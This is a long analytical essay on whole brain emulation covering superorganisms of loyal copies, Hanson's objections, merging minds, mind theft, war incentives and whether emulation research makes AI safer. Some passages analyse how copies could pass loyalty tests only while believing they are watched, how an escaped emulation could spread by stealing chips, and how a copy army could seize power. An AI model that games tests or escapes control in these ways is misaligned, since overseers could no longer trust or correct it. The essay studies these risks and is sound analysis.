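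Shulman estimates that running copies of an emulation at its peak might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that works eight hours a day at 75% of its best produces a quarter of what the same hardware could produce by running peak copies around the clock.

A self-interested copy would rather escape than let its owner delete it. But some people already hold views on which deletion isn't so bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and on some versions of this view, deleting a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards saying that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman acknowledges, that question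 is about becoming a copy and doesn't show that anyone would accept deletion because a separate copy lives on. Others might fear death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

Copying also makes loyalty easier to test. Examiners could put copies of one emulation through psychological tests and staged temptations, monitor their software as it runs, and keep the file if the copies pass. New experiences might later change a copy's values, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with a fresh copy of the tested file.

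Superorganisms could then outbid everyone else for hardware. Suppose hardware rents for $10 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns just enough to pay for it. If a superorganism's member can earn $20 an hour on the same hardware, the superorganism can offer $15, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run. Superorganisms would also find it easier to improve their workers by trial and error, because the failed copies would accept deletion. When they found a better worker, they could limit its numbers to keep profits high, because loyal members wouldn't make unauthorised copies of themselves.

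A government could ban all this, but Shulman expects a ban to put its country at a disadvantage if other countries don't adopt one. A permissive country whose economy doubled every few weeks might soon be strong enough to disarm the rest.

A superorganism might also be more willing to start a war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would see the loss as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, since it could use the spoils to build new hardware and run new copies.

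The example leaves out how vulnerable the winner would be while it rebuilt. To grow back from a tenth of its size, it would need to double its hardware more than three times. That would take about ten weeks if hardware doubled every three weeks, but about five years at the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's model. A third power could attack in that time. A superorganism's indifference to its members' deaths would therefore make it more dangerous mainly if it had only one rival or could rebuild very quickly.

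### How the same copies could serve a tyrant or enforce a treaty

Tyrants depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, take bribes or change their minds. Shulman points out that a superorganism could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies of one tested file, and replace each copy before its loyalties could drift. It might assign one officer to every resident. Such a force could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying or protect a liberal constitution. It could also keep a totalitarian government in power permanently, which would be an existential risk. Testing and resetting work for either purpose because they preserve whatever loyalties the original had.

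Treaties often fail because governments don't trust inspectors from a rival country, who might also be spies. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could send joint teams, with copies from each side. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering, and all its members would check their sensory feeds. Each member could independently warn the outside world of a violation. The teams would send only short, public messages, to stop anyone from passing on secrets in code, and regular resets would erase whatever else they had seen. A government could let such a team search its military sites without giving its rival useful information.

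If every major power joined, the system could grow into a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists problems a singleton could solve, including arms races and the danger that one state uses a technological lead to harm everyone else. A singleton could also stop the competition that strips emulations of their values. Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a bad singleton more likely but reduce the risks of endless competition without one.

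Identical officers share every weakness, so a lie or bribe that works on one should work on all of them, and resetting them restores the weakness along with the loyalty. Someone trying to corrupt a joint team would instead have to fool at least two different minds that watch each other.

Cost would limit both for a long time. If one emulation needs about 20,000 of today's AI chips, an officer for each of eight billion humans would take 160 trillion chips, ten million times as many as were operating at the end of 2025. An officer for every emulation would only double the hardware cost. A government could watch most people with much cheaper AI and reserve emulations for posts that require trust.

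Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defences so much stronger than attack that each community can ignore its rivals. Assadi reasons that if competition is certain to decide the future when all three are absent, the probability that it does so is at least the probability that all three fail. If someone gave each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had failed, that minimum would be one in eight. Shulman's monitoring teams could bring about the first or second condition, but a conquest by identical soldiers could too.

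### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, disputes nearly every step in the argument that useful copies would lead to a single ruling group. He first argues that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. A thousand copies who all want to finish a bridge, for example, still need plans, schedules and some way to settle who is right about the foundations. He adds that groups with different values often cooperate well.

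Hanson suspects that Shulman imagines a mind's values as something like a small file, which a large organisation could install everywhere with almost no effort. But a brain's values may not be separable from the rest of it. Parts of an organisation that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

He also thinks that running brief copies of one central emulation would slow innovation. If copies of an engineer spend years on ships, bridges and engines, each learns things the others don't, and there may be no easy way to combine their minds. A superorganism that keeps returning to one file must choose a version that is fairly good at everything, and it may lose each job to a specialist. Training emulations to be more loyal would probably damage something else, such as mental agility, because biological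 and cultural evolution have long shaped humans to be loyal members of teams.

Most of the gains Shulman describes could be achieved more easily through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and for most of history societies managed without making them devoted to a superorganism. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can't pay to continue. Competition would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but that is a much smaller change than favouring people who live for the group. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway, to stop outsiders from stealing or enslaving their members, and once a legal system existed, applying it among copies would take little extra effort.

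Hanson's last objection is that smaller groups already share values more closely than larger ones. The parts of one brain share them more closely than a family does, and a team more closely than a nation. If emulations made shared values easier to achieve, he would expect somewhat larger groups, but not a sudden jump to a single group that runs the world. In a short addition to the post, he accepts that all the workers in some trades may be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little better.

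Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives a reason to doubt that the historical pattern would hold. Human companies stop growing partly because their staff pursue their own interests, and the cost of managing this rises faster than the number of staff. If every worker were an AI system that shared the chief executive's aims, most of that cost would disappear, and a company could grow far larger. A country might even place its whole economy under copies of one system to outcompete other countries.

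This is a good answer to Hanson when workers share an aim, but copying a person doesn't guarantee a shared aim. A selfish man's copies have identical values, yet each wants the last computer for himself. A reader of Hanson's post similarly argued that what matters is whether the copies put the group's needs above their own lives.

### Which of Shulman's steps survive

Peak copies could still be used in almost the same way without devotion to a group. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work and to cut costs by a factor of two or three. These copies only have to regard their own ending as a part of life that they won't remember.

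Loyalty tests would still be useful, but less so. Hanson expects owners to place emulations in simulations that the emulations can't tell from reality, so an emulation in any unusual situation would suspect a test and behave well. Such tests would make it reliable while it believes someone may be watching, but owners wouldn't learn what it would do with real power and no fear of punishment.

Resetting an emulation to an earlier state can prevent its values from drifting, but it also erases what the emulation has learned since then. This hardly matters for a guard or an inspector, but a scientist who forgot each day's results would need very good notes to be useful. An owner who keeps an emulation running for a long time to preserve what it has learned risks a change in its values.

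The argument about outbidding supports a narrower conclusion than Shulman draws. Competition could drive out emulations that refuse to be deleted after a task, because the productivity gain from deletion is large and wages are too low to support a less efficient worker. It wouldn't necessarily drive out self-interested emulations that agree to deletion by contract. Selection would then produce emulations that take deletion lightly, a considerable change in human values, but it wouldn't merge them into superorganisms.

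The argument does not show that market competition would normally produce a singleton. But Hanson's objections are mostly about efficiency, and a government might want identical police even if they were inefficient. His book describes "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, which trust their members more than families do today. He expects about a thousand clans to earn most wages, and favouritism within clans to be a serious problem. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, partly because they could fill trusted posts with short-lived copies of themselves, an arrangement close to Shulman's police force. A ruler who deliberately builds such a force is therefore a more credible danger than evolution towards a single superorganism.

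If AI systems take over most work first, the same pressures will apply to them. Shulman made this argument for both kinds of mind in a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. AI developers, however, can try to train a shared aim directly, without having to find a person who already accepts it.

### Merging minds

Hanson's objection about innovation assumes that copies can't easily combine what they have learned. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies staffed by AI, predicts that millions of copies of AI workers will share all their know-how. Sotala and Valpola examine whether human minds could do something similar by merging, which they call coalescence.

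One proposal for joining two emulated minds is modelled on the link between the two halves of the brain, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut this link, each half behaves in some ways like a separate mind, with its own knowledge and attention. Connecting two brains with a similar number of fibres might make them behave in some ways like a single mind. Electrodes in living people provide only hundreds of connections, but if two emulations run on the same computer, a programmer could connect a neuron in one to a neuron in the other as easily as two neurons in the same brain. If each fibre fires a few times a second, the link would carry about a billion signals a second, which a data centre could handle.

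Making the connection useful would be harder. Neurons in the cortex learn what signals from neighbouring regions mean, and two adult brains have learned different codes. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. They suggest that emulations willing to be experimented on and deleted could find the technique by trial and error.

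An economist and a physicist who merged might notice connections that neither could have found by asking the other questions. Merging could also prevent group members from leaving the work to others, since they would no longer have separate interests. Two minds with different goals might even merge to form an alliance. For example, a mind devoted to Finland's economy could merge with one devoted to Sweden's and pursue both goals, and neither could later betray the other.

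Minds might refuse to merge because they want privacy or fear losing themselves. Minds that do merge might discover too late that they disagree. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge and then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also offer a mind for merging that was designed with false beliefs or hidden aims to damage the group from within.

If merging gave workers a large advantage, selection would favour those who cared least about remaining separate people. Sotala and Valpola compare the result to bacteria, which take in useful genes from one another and do not need a fixed genetic identity. Merged minds might trade memories in the same way until they differed only in their basic goals. Minds with open-ended goals would then have an advantage. For example, a mind that wanted only to multiply would outcompete one that also wanted to protect a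 particular landmark.

Merging would answer Hanson's point about innovation but weaken Shulman's method of preserving values. A superorganism would want to absorb what its specialists had learned but not any change in their loyalties. Sotala and Valpola list this as an unanswered question. Until someone can separate knowledge from values, every merger would require new loyalty tests.

### Choosing the first people to scan

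Shulman proposes shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that any superorganisms or singleton that follow will keep more human values. The choice of first emulations could matter a great deal if computers are plentiful when emulation arrives and only a handful of people have been scanned.

Nobody knows who would be emulated. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan's complaint that Hanson's whole forecast depends on this and that no standard theory predicts it. Caplan expects employers to choose humble workaholics who never complain. Hanson replies that unless someone scans people by force, those who volunteer for a fatal scan must expect decent treatment. That gives the first volunteers some bargaining power before the scan, but afterwards they would depend on the owner of the file to keep the bargain.

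Examiners could test an emulation far more thoroughly than any human candidate, because they could begin each trial from the same state. If it would betray its employer in one situation out of a thousand, 3,000 varied trials would have a 95% chance of catching it. At $40,000 an hour, that many one-hour trials would cost $120 million. But the emulation might still betray its employer in one situation out of a million, and a billion copies, each facing a different situation, would then produce about a thousand betrayals. Some situations, such as holding power that nobody can take back, are also hard to stage convincingly.

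The tests would influence who could volunteer. Examiners would presumably delete thousands of copies, which might be wrong, so they would need volunteers who don't mind this. Superorganisms depend on the same attitude. Someone who strongly objected to deletion might better protect ordinary human values, but would be much less likely to agree to the tests.

Even if the founders were chosen well, continued competition could lead later employers to select and edit the founders' descendants until little of the original character remained. To prevent this, the founders, or people they trusted, would have to gain enough control over copying and editing. Shulman's proposal therefore requires both finding people with good values and giving them or their allies a power that would be very dangerous if misused.

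## Theft, war and the seizure of power

Whoever controls the copying and editing of emulations will keep that control only while nobody else can break into the computers. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger of emulation is closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They considered emulation comparatively safe if computer owners can in practice decide what their machines run, but thought it more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

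An emulation can think only while a computer runs it, and it needs more computers to run more copies of itself. If owners can defend their machines, an emulation that wants more copies has to buy or rent computers, so other people can limit how many it makes. If owners can't defend their machines, it can copy itself onto them without permission, and each new copy can help steal more machines.

Eckersley and Sandberg also noted that malware could erase an emulation without damaging the computer, which might make an emulation easier to assassinate than a biological human. The attacker could then use the computer. Someone who captured a data centre could delete the emulations there and run copies of themselves instead, whereas an army that conquers a city still has to govern its residents.

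*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, singles out one of the paper's scenarios, "The Attacker Always Wins", as intriguing and disturbing. If attackers always won, any group could lose its computers, and everyone running on them, to whoever attacked next, so each group would have a reason to attack first. The opening post adds that a capable AI that was not an emulation would probably find it easy to hack or enslave one. If such AI arrives first, emulations will face these attackers from the start.

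### What a thief could do with a stolen mind

Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft because it could lead to "torture, slavery, exposed secrets, and lost investments". A thief who stole a trained emulation would get its training without paying for it. Forced labour would be most profitable at first, while skilled emulations are scarce and earn far more than their hardware costs. A stolen copy might refuse to work, but its captor could restart it from the same file and try different threats, bribes or lies. The most effective lie might be to simulate the copy's own office, so that it believed it was still working for its employer.

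People who know secrets would be especially attractive targets. A human prisoner can keep a secret by holding out through one interrogation, but a copy would have to hold out every time, with no memory of the earlier attempts. If each new approach has a 1% chance of working, 300 approaches have a 95% chance of at least one success. At $40,000 an hour, 300 one-hour interrogations would cost $12 million, which an intelligence agency might well pay. If an emulation needed only eight chips, the same interrogations would cost about $5,000. After the theft, the victim's employer could change its passwords, but not the design of a weapon already in service.

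A thief could also demand a ransom. Backups would protect the victim against a threat of deletion, but not against a threat to run a copy in pain for years. A family that paid could not check that the thief had destroyed every copy.

A state that stole the emulation file of one weapons engineer could gain a trained workforce overnight if it had enough hardware. Running 10,000 copies would take 200 million of today's chips, more than 12 times the number operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If each copy needed only eight chips, 80,000 would be enough.

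Stealing computers may be more useful to someone seeking power than stealing minds, because stolen minds don't share the thief's aims. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, discussed how an emulation could use extra resources in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). At present, a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a weak organisation. But an emulation could avoid much of the work of managing by copying itself, so 1,000 times the resources could give it 1,000 times the capacity.

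Eckersley worried that people with dangerous personality traits, such as sociopaths, could gain power through emulation. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) similarly argues for choosing the first person to be emulated carefully, since the emulation will start with that person's character and probably have access to the internet. Its claim that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence is too strong, but a person of ordinary intelligence with thousands of loyal copies could still do great harm.

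The law might not help the victims. A Gizmodo article that quotes Sandberg raises the possibility that courts would treat an emulation as a non-person, leaving it open to destructive editing. Police might then treat the kidnapping of an emulation as software piracy. In 2022 the philosopher Chomanski argued in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. This seems right for theft, because an emulation can't secure the computer it runs on, and whoever controls that computer can pause, copy or delete it. A kind owner with poor security therefore isn't much protection.

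### How fast a copy could spread

Suppose an emulation escapes onto one stolen cluster of chips. Each copy then spends a day breaking into enough chips for one more copy and sends itself there over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. The table compares an emulation that needs 20,000 of today's chips with one that needs eight, assuming that each emulation's file fills its chips' memory, at 80 gigabytes per chip, and that nobody fights back.

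| | 20,000 chips per copy | 8 chips per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 1,600 terabytes | 0.64 terabytes |
| Time to send it | 15 days | 9 minutes |
| Copies that fit in a data centre with 100,000 chips | 5 | 12,500 |
| Time to capture 1.6 million chips, a tenth of those operating at the end of 2025 | 100 days | 18 days |
| Copies running by then | 80 | 200,000 |

The larger emulation spreads slowly mainly because its file is big. Over a line ten times as fast, the emulation would capture the same number of chips in about 16 days, but there would still be only 80 copies.

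Owners would of course fight back. If each copy makes another every T days, and defenders find and delete it after D days on average, it leaves behind

R = D / T

copies. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For the larger emulation T is about 16 days, so defenders have roughly two weeks to find each copy. They would probably need only minutes, because 20,000 chips rent for $40,000 an hour and their owner would notice that paying customers' work had stopped. For the smaller emulation T is about one day, and the missing hardware rents for $16 an hour. A large company might not notice such a loss for weeks, so R could easily be above 10.

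An outbreak of stolen emulations is therefore very unlikely while each emulation needs as many chips as it would today, but it becomes a serious danger if that number falls by a factor of thousands. Even then, a thief who only wanted work done would probably run purpose-built AI on the stolen chips, because it would be more productive. That wouldn't matter to emulations that stole chips to survive or multiply.

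### Whether defenders can keep up

Recent results favour attackers, at least against weak opposition. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its tests, AI models had taken over a simulated company network with no active defenders.

Without defenders, an attacker can keep trying after each failure. Suppose a network has five barriers and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each, independently of the others. One attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, but 100 attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. If each failed attempt carries a 20% risk that defenders will notice and shut the attacker out for good, the overall chance of success falls to about 14%. An attacker with a 90% chance of passing each barrier would still have an 88% chance of success under the same risk, so watching the network helps less as attackers improve.

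Defenders can use the same AI models, and they have some advantages over attackers. A company can search its own source code for flaws before releasing a program, whereas outsiders often have to probe a running system. One fix protects every machine that installs it. If searching becomes cheap enough, developers might remove nearly all the serious flaws before attackers see the program. A computer that only runs emulations would also need far less software than an office network, so its makers would have less to check. But many owners install fixes late, and an attacker can always try to bribe or deceive the staff.

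Encryption would make stolen files useless without the key, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so an emulation would normally be decrypted whenever it was running. In 2015, Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that engineers could build computers that are encrypted "all the way down", but that nobody did because they are less convenient. Chip makers have since begun to sell processors that encrypt a program's memory while it runs, though researchers have repeatedly found ways round the protection.

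He also discussed shutdown codes for military drones that would work only if several keyholders took part, and warned that thieves could steal the keys and operators could disable the mechanism. Emulation hardware could similarly refuse to start a new copy unless, say, three of five keyholders approved. This would make it harder for one dishonest administrator to raise an army of copies. It wouldn't stop a government from sending soldiers to seize the data centre's chips, though encryption might keep the government from accessing the minds stored there.

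Present-day results are weak evidence about the late 2040s, the earliest plausible date for a human emulation. By then AI may have helped defenders rebuild most important software, or it may have kept attackers permanently ahead.

### Whether to publish the research

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about openness also depended on whether people can secure the computers that run emulations. They thought that openness would make the technology safer if people can, but that it may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They found some arguments that the computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

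In a secure world, openness helps because it lets many groups build emulations, which prevents any single company or government from getting a monopoly, and lets outsiders inspect the software for flaws. In an insecure world, it also lets thieves run whatever they steal. Eckersley thought opening up AI development might similarly prevent a small group from consolidating power, but said people would have to weigh that against the drawbacks.

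The results from 2026 make the hopeful assumption harder to rely on, but they don't yet justify secrecy. Amateurs already run models built from published fly brain maps, and these pose no threat. The most dangerous item would be the scan of a particular trained person, and researchers can publish their methods and software without publishing anyone's scan. The decision whether to publish human-scale software can probably wait until it is closer to working. Waiting also keeps both options open, since researchers can't take back a program once they publish it.

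### Reasons to strike first

Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another might have an incentive to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate in ways nobody expected. A simple model shows how fear can produce this result. Suppose two rivals each hold half the world's computers. Each values the whole at 1 and its present half at ½, and a war costs each of them c. Whoever strikes first wins everything with probability ½ + a, where a is the advantage of surprise. If a ruler thinks the other side will attack with probability s, attacking first has the better expected result when

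s > (c − a) / (c + a)

If c is 0.3 and a, the value of surprise, is 0.1, a ruler should attack only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do so. If a rises to 0.25, the threshold falls to 9%. Once a exceeds c, the ruler does better by attacking even if the rival is certain to stay peaceful.

Emulation could change a, c and s in ways that increase the danger. Software attacks can be sudden, which raises a. They can also erase a rival's emulations while leaving the computers intact, which lowers c. Precautions could raise s, because a rival may mistake them for preparations to attack. Emulations running at five times human speed would have the equivalent of ten days to plan during a crisis that gave human leaders two days to negotiate.

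Unequal access to emulation gives states another motive to attack. If a state expects its half share to shrink to a fifth once its rival has emulations, it is better off attacking beforehand whenever its losses from war would be less than 0.3 of the total, even if surprise gives no advantage. States might gain such a lead through ruthlessness. Oesterheld suggests in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that scanned children might adapt to an emulated world more easily than adults, which could favour countries willing to scan them.

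Rulers would act on their beliefs about a and c, which could be wrong. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which draws on wargames, finds that overconfidence in cyber weapons encourages more aggressive campaigns against an enemy's nuclear forces, and that fear of their own side's weaknesses encourages leaders to delegate launch decisions in advance or automate them. A government that wrongly believed it could erase a rival's emulations before they responded might start a war it would lose.

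One counterargument is that a strong advantage for attackers makes wars shorter, more decisive and less costly, as in the formal model analysed in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024). States in the model also spend less on arms, because being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger army. But this result compares wars that are already happening, so total harm could still rise if the same advantage makes wars more frequent. A short war could also be disastrous if the winner gained permanent control of all emulations.

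We can mostly only guess how warlike emulations would be. Hanson thinks their poverty would make war more likely but their age would make it less likely, since most would be 50 or older in subjective years. He expects them to fear war's destruction even if they don't fear death, and he predicts fewer small wars but more big ones. He is extrapolating from present-day societies, and the first emulations may have little say in whether they go to war if human governments own them.

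### Humans against emulations

Humans might turn violent as emulations gained power, especially if wages fell. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* rejects Hanson's expectation that humans could live on their investments. It argues that much cleverer emulations would find a way to take that income, and that humans would then go extinct unless the emulations chose to support them. This assumes that emulations would be united against humans as well as much cleverer, and copying brains would not by itself make them either. But a government that believed the argument would have good reason to act against emulations while it still could.

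Humans would easily win an early war against emulations, because they would own the power stations and chip factories and could switch the emulations off. Knowing this, some emulations might hide copies abroad or look for human allies, and their owners could easily take that for the start of a revolt. Legal protection against deletion would give emulations less reason to hide, and it would be easiest to offer while there are few of them.

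### Populations that a few bombs could destroy

Scientific American also points out that if emulations lived in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could kill all of them. Hanson expects such cities because fast minds notice delays. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would need to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

At five times human speed, the same calculation gives 3,000 kilometres. The chips running each emulation would still have to be close together, but a population could spread across a continent and hold normal conversations. The danger therefore depends on emulations running far faster than current chips allow, or on owners housing them close together to get cheap power and cooling.

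Backups would protect emulations further. At an assumed $15 a terabyte, storing 1,600 terabytes costs $24,000, about a twenty-thousandth of the price of the chips that run the emulation. Emulations could keep copies in many countries and, if destroyed, lose only their memories since the last backup. But backups need computers to run on, so emulations who lost most of their hardware in a war would depend on whoever still had chip factories, possibly the enemy, to run them again.

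## Whether emulation research makes the arrival of advanced AI safer

Despite the risks of theft and war, many AI safety researchers once hoped that emulations would arrive before other advanced AI. They feared AI systems with goals nobody intended, and an emulation would at least start with human goals. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll from a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. That optimism has since faded, partly because emulation research could speed up other AI and partly because other AI now looks likely to come first.

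### The case for emulations first

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Shulman, treated emulations as a temporary stage, because emulated researchers could design AGI as human researchers can, only faster. She expected a world with emulations, like today's world, to give way to one of four lasting outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion that people control, or one that they don't. She thought that getting emulations before AGI probably improved the odds of a good outcome.

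One argument that emulations would be safer than other forms of advanced AI is that people already know a great deal about human minds. They could decide in advance whom to scan, how to test the emulations and which institutions would give them good incentives. It is much harder to prepare rules for an AI whose design nobody has seen.

Emulations running on fast hardware could also keep a closer watch on the AI programs they were testing. As computers improved, the emulations would speed up along with the programs, so the programs wouldn't seem to them to be getting any faster. Salamon adds that researchers who think fast have more time to think for each unit of computing power. That would encourage them to work out how an AI design behaves before building it, instead of relying on brute force.

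Salamon drew an example from the nuclear arms race, in which the United States had nuclear weapons four years before any other country. She calculated that if the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and reached emulation first, and its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

At five times human speed, roughly the ceiling on current chips, an emulation would have 20 years to think during a four-year lead, and two and a half years during a six-month lead. The 400 to 1,600 emulations that the world's AI chips could have run at the end of 2025 would do as much research in four years as 2,000 to 8,000 ordinary people. That is a modest amount, and a government or company with a four-year lead could hire 8,000 people for far less money, without killing and scanning anyone. Emulations might still help with a problem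 that has to be solved one step at a time, because each could think about it for 20 years without interruption.

The other speed advantages shrink as well. Emulations running at five times human speed would get a fifth as much computing per day of their own time, which would give them only a mild incentive to prefer theory. If the links between chips hold emulations to that speed while AI programs get faster, the emulations will gradually find the programs harder to monitor.

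### How the research could produce a different kind of AI

Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. More research funding could speed up the neuroscience, which she considered the most likely bottleneck. But better neuroscience, scanning and hardware would also speed up neuromorphic AI.

Neuromorphic AI could easily arrive before emulation because it requires less understanding of the brain. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns but not how the brain produces fear, affection or guilt, an emulation project would still have work to do, but an AI company could take the learning method, fill the gaps with ordinary software and train the result to do whatever the company wanted. The product might be very capable and have none of the human values that made emulation attractive.

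At a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, participants estimated an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation. They leaned very narrowly towards the view that accelerating emulation research would increase the risk from AI. The 85% figure was a small group's informal guess, but it helped turn opinion against accelerating emulation research, which had been a popular idea two years earlier.

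How much AI developers would gain from brain research is still disputed. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which researchers chose the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the 100 most cited authors in AI did. At a 2019 workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Randal Koene, founder of the emulation charity Carboncopies, raised the worry that emulation research might reveal the crucial insight for dangerous AI. He and Sandberg concluded that it wouldn't necessarily do so, since an emulation project mainly needs to reproduce the low-level workings of neurons and could succeed without anyone learning why they produce intelligence.

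That description is fair in principle, but in practice researchers plan to rely on models that predict what neurons do. A model that predicts how neurons learn could be useful to an AI developer long before anyone had a complete brain to apply it to.

### Two transitions or one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a separate reason to prefer that AI come first, which *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) restates. The argument is that AI designed from scratch will eventually be more powerful than emulations because it doesn't have to keep the brain's architecture, so humanity must go through the dangerous transition to such AI sooner or later. If emulations come first, humanity faces the risks of their arrival and then those of AI, whereas AI that comes first and goes well can help manage the arrival of emulations.

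Let r₁ be the risk of a catastrophe when emulations arrive, r₂ the risk when AI arrives later in a world that has emulations, and r₀ the risk when AI arrives without them. Getting emulations first is safer if

r₁ + (1 − r₁) · r₂ < r₀

Suppose r₀ is 20% and r₁ is 5%. Then r₂ has to be below 15.8%, so emulations would have to make the later transition about a fifth safer to justify the extra risk. That condition isn't very demanding, and Eth thought emulations would meet it. He reasoned that if a team of very able emulated researchers couldn't build AI safely, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. Emulations could also supply far more examples and feedback to AI systems that learn human values from people. And the first emulations would probably be less dangerous than the first AI, because the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken over.

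The condition becomes harder to meet once neuromorphic AI is included. Suppose the total risk is 10% if emulations come first, 20% if AI designed from scratch does, and 30% if neuromorphic AI does. A push for emulation that beats neuromorphic AI with probability p then carries a risk of

10% · p + 30% · (1 − p)

This risk is below 20% only if p is above one half. If p were 15%, as the 2011 workshop's estimate suggests, the risk would be 27%, and the push would do more harm than good. These risk levels are invented, but they show why people who agree that emulations are safer could still oppose research on them.

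Eth drew the same comparison as a J-shaped curve, plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain. On this curve, safety first falls as designs become more brain-like, because they are messier and harder to give chosen values. It then rises steeply for designs so close to a human brain that they have human values too. Bostrom agreed that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three.

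To reach the safe end of the curve, Eth recommended research on nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside the cells of a living brain. He thought faster progress on probes would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, because he doubted that emulation was possible without such recordings, while neuromorphic AI might need only general principles of how the brain works. He accepted that probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake ordinary AI, but considered this less important. He expected emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, so a small speed-up could change which came first, whereas ordinary AI would probably arrive much earlier or later than both.

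If ordinary AI is much further ahead than emulation, as forecasts now suggest, probes are unlikely to change which arrives first. Another part of Eth's case has also weakened. He thought specifying values such as fairness for a machine would be extremely hard, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that language models already learn a rich picture of human values from text. This solves the half of the problem that Eth emphasised most. The other half remains, because a system that has learned what people value may not act on it.

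### The argument that emulation research does net harm

Critics of emulation research have since broadened the worry about neuromorphic AI. They agree that a true human emulation would be extremely valuable, because it could improve itself and then help protect humanity from dangerous AI, but they argue that the benefits come only at the end. A project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem produces knowledge that AI companies can use, but no trustworthy emulated person. Since most ambitious projects stall partway, the critics expect emulation research to do more harm than good.

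The term "partial brain emulation" can cover anything that captures some of what makes brains powerful, even if it doesn't resemble a mind. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron might qualify, since a developer could copy it billions of times and train the resulting network. Researchers would want to emulate a mouse as a test before attempting a human. That emulation might be even more useful, because someone else could enlarge its cortex many times over and train it on human tasks.

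Supporters of emulation have suggested several ways round this problem, and the critics reject each of them:

- A project could copy the brain without trying to understand it. But any method that can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex first, and nobody has a practical plan that avoids modelling the parts.
- Machine learning could fill the gaps in the data. But it is easier to train a model to be useful than to make it think as a human does, so the gaps would tend to fill with something capable and alien.
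- Researchers could model only fast electrical signals and leave out learning. But the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then fail to form a new idea, which makes it about as useful as existing language models.
- A single project could keep everything secret until it succeeded. But it would need many specialists and many years, and knowledge that something is possible tends to leak.

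The objection to leaving out learning is convincing, because an emulation without plasticity can't carry out research. The claim that half-finished work would help AI companies is harder to assess. The critics concede that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. They say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough, which may be true but leaves them without a clear example of the harm they predict. Such ideas are at least in demand. One company, Flourish, reportedly has $500 million to collect brain data and look for the brain's core algorithm.

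### Byrnes's defence of mapping connectomes

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that a project aimed at a complete human emulation would probably do harm. But he thinks mapping whole-brain connectomes is one of the most promising things neuroscience could do for AI safety, and he defends this view by distinguishing two parts of the brain.

In his view, the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and this is what an AI developer would want to copy. A whole-brain map would add little to what developers can already find out about that algorithm, because neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a connectome wouldn't show the algorithm running.

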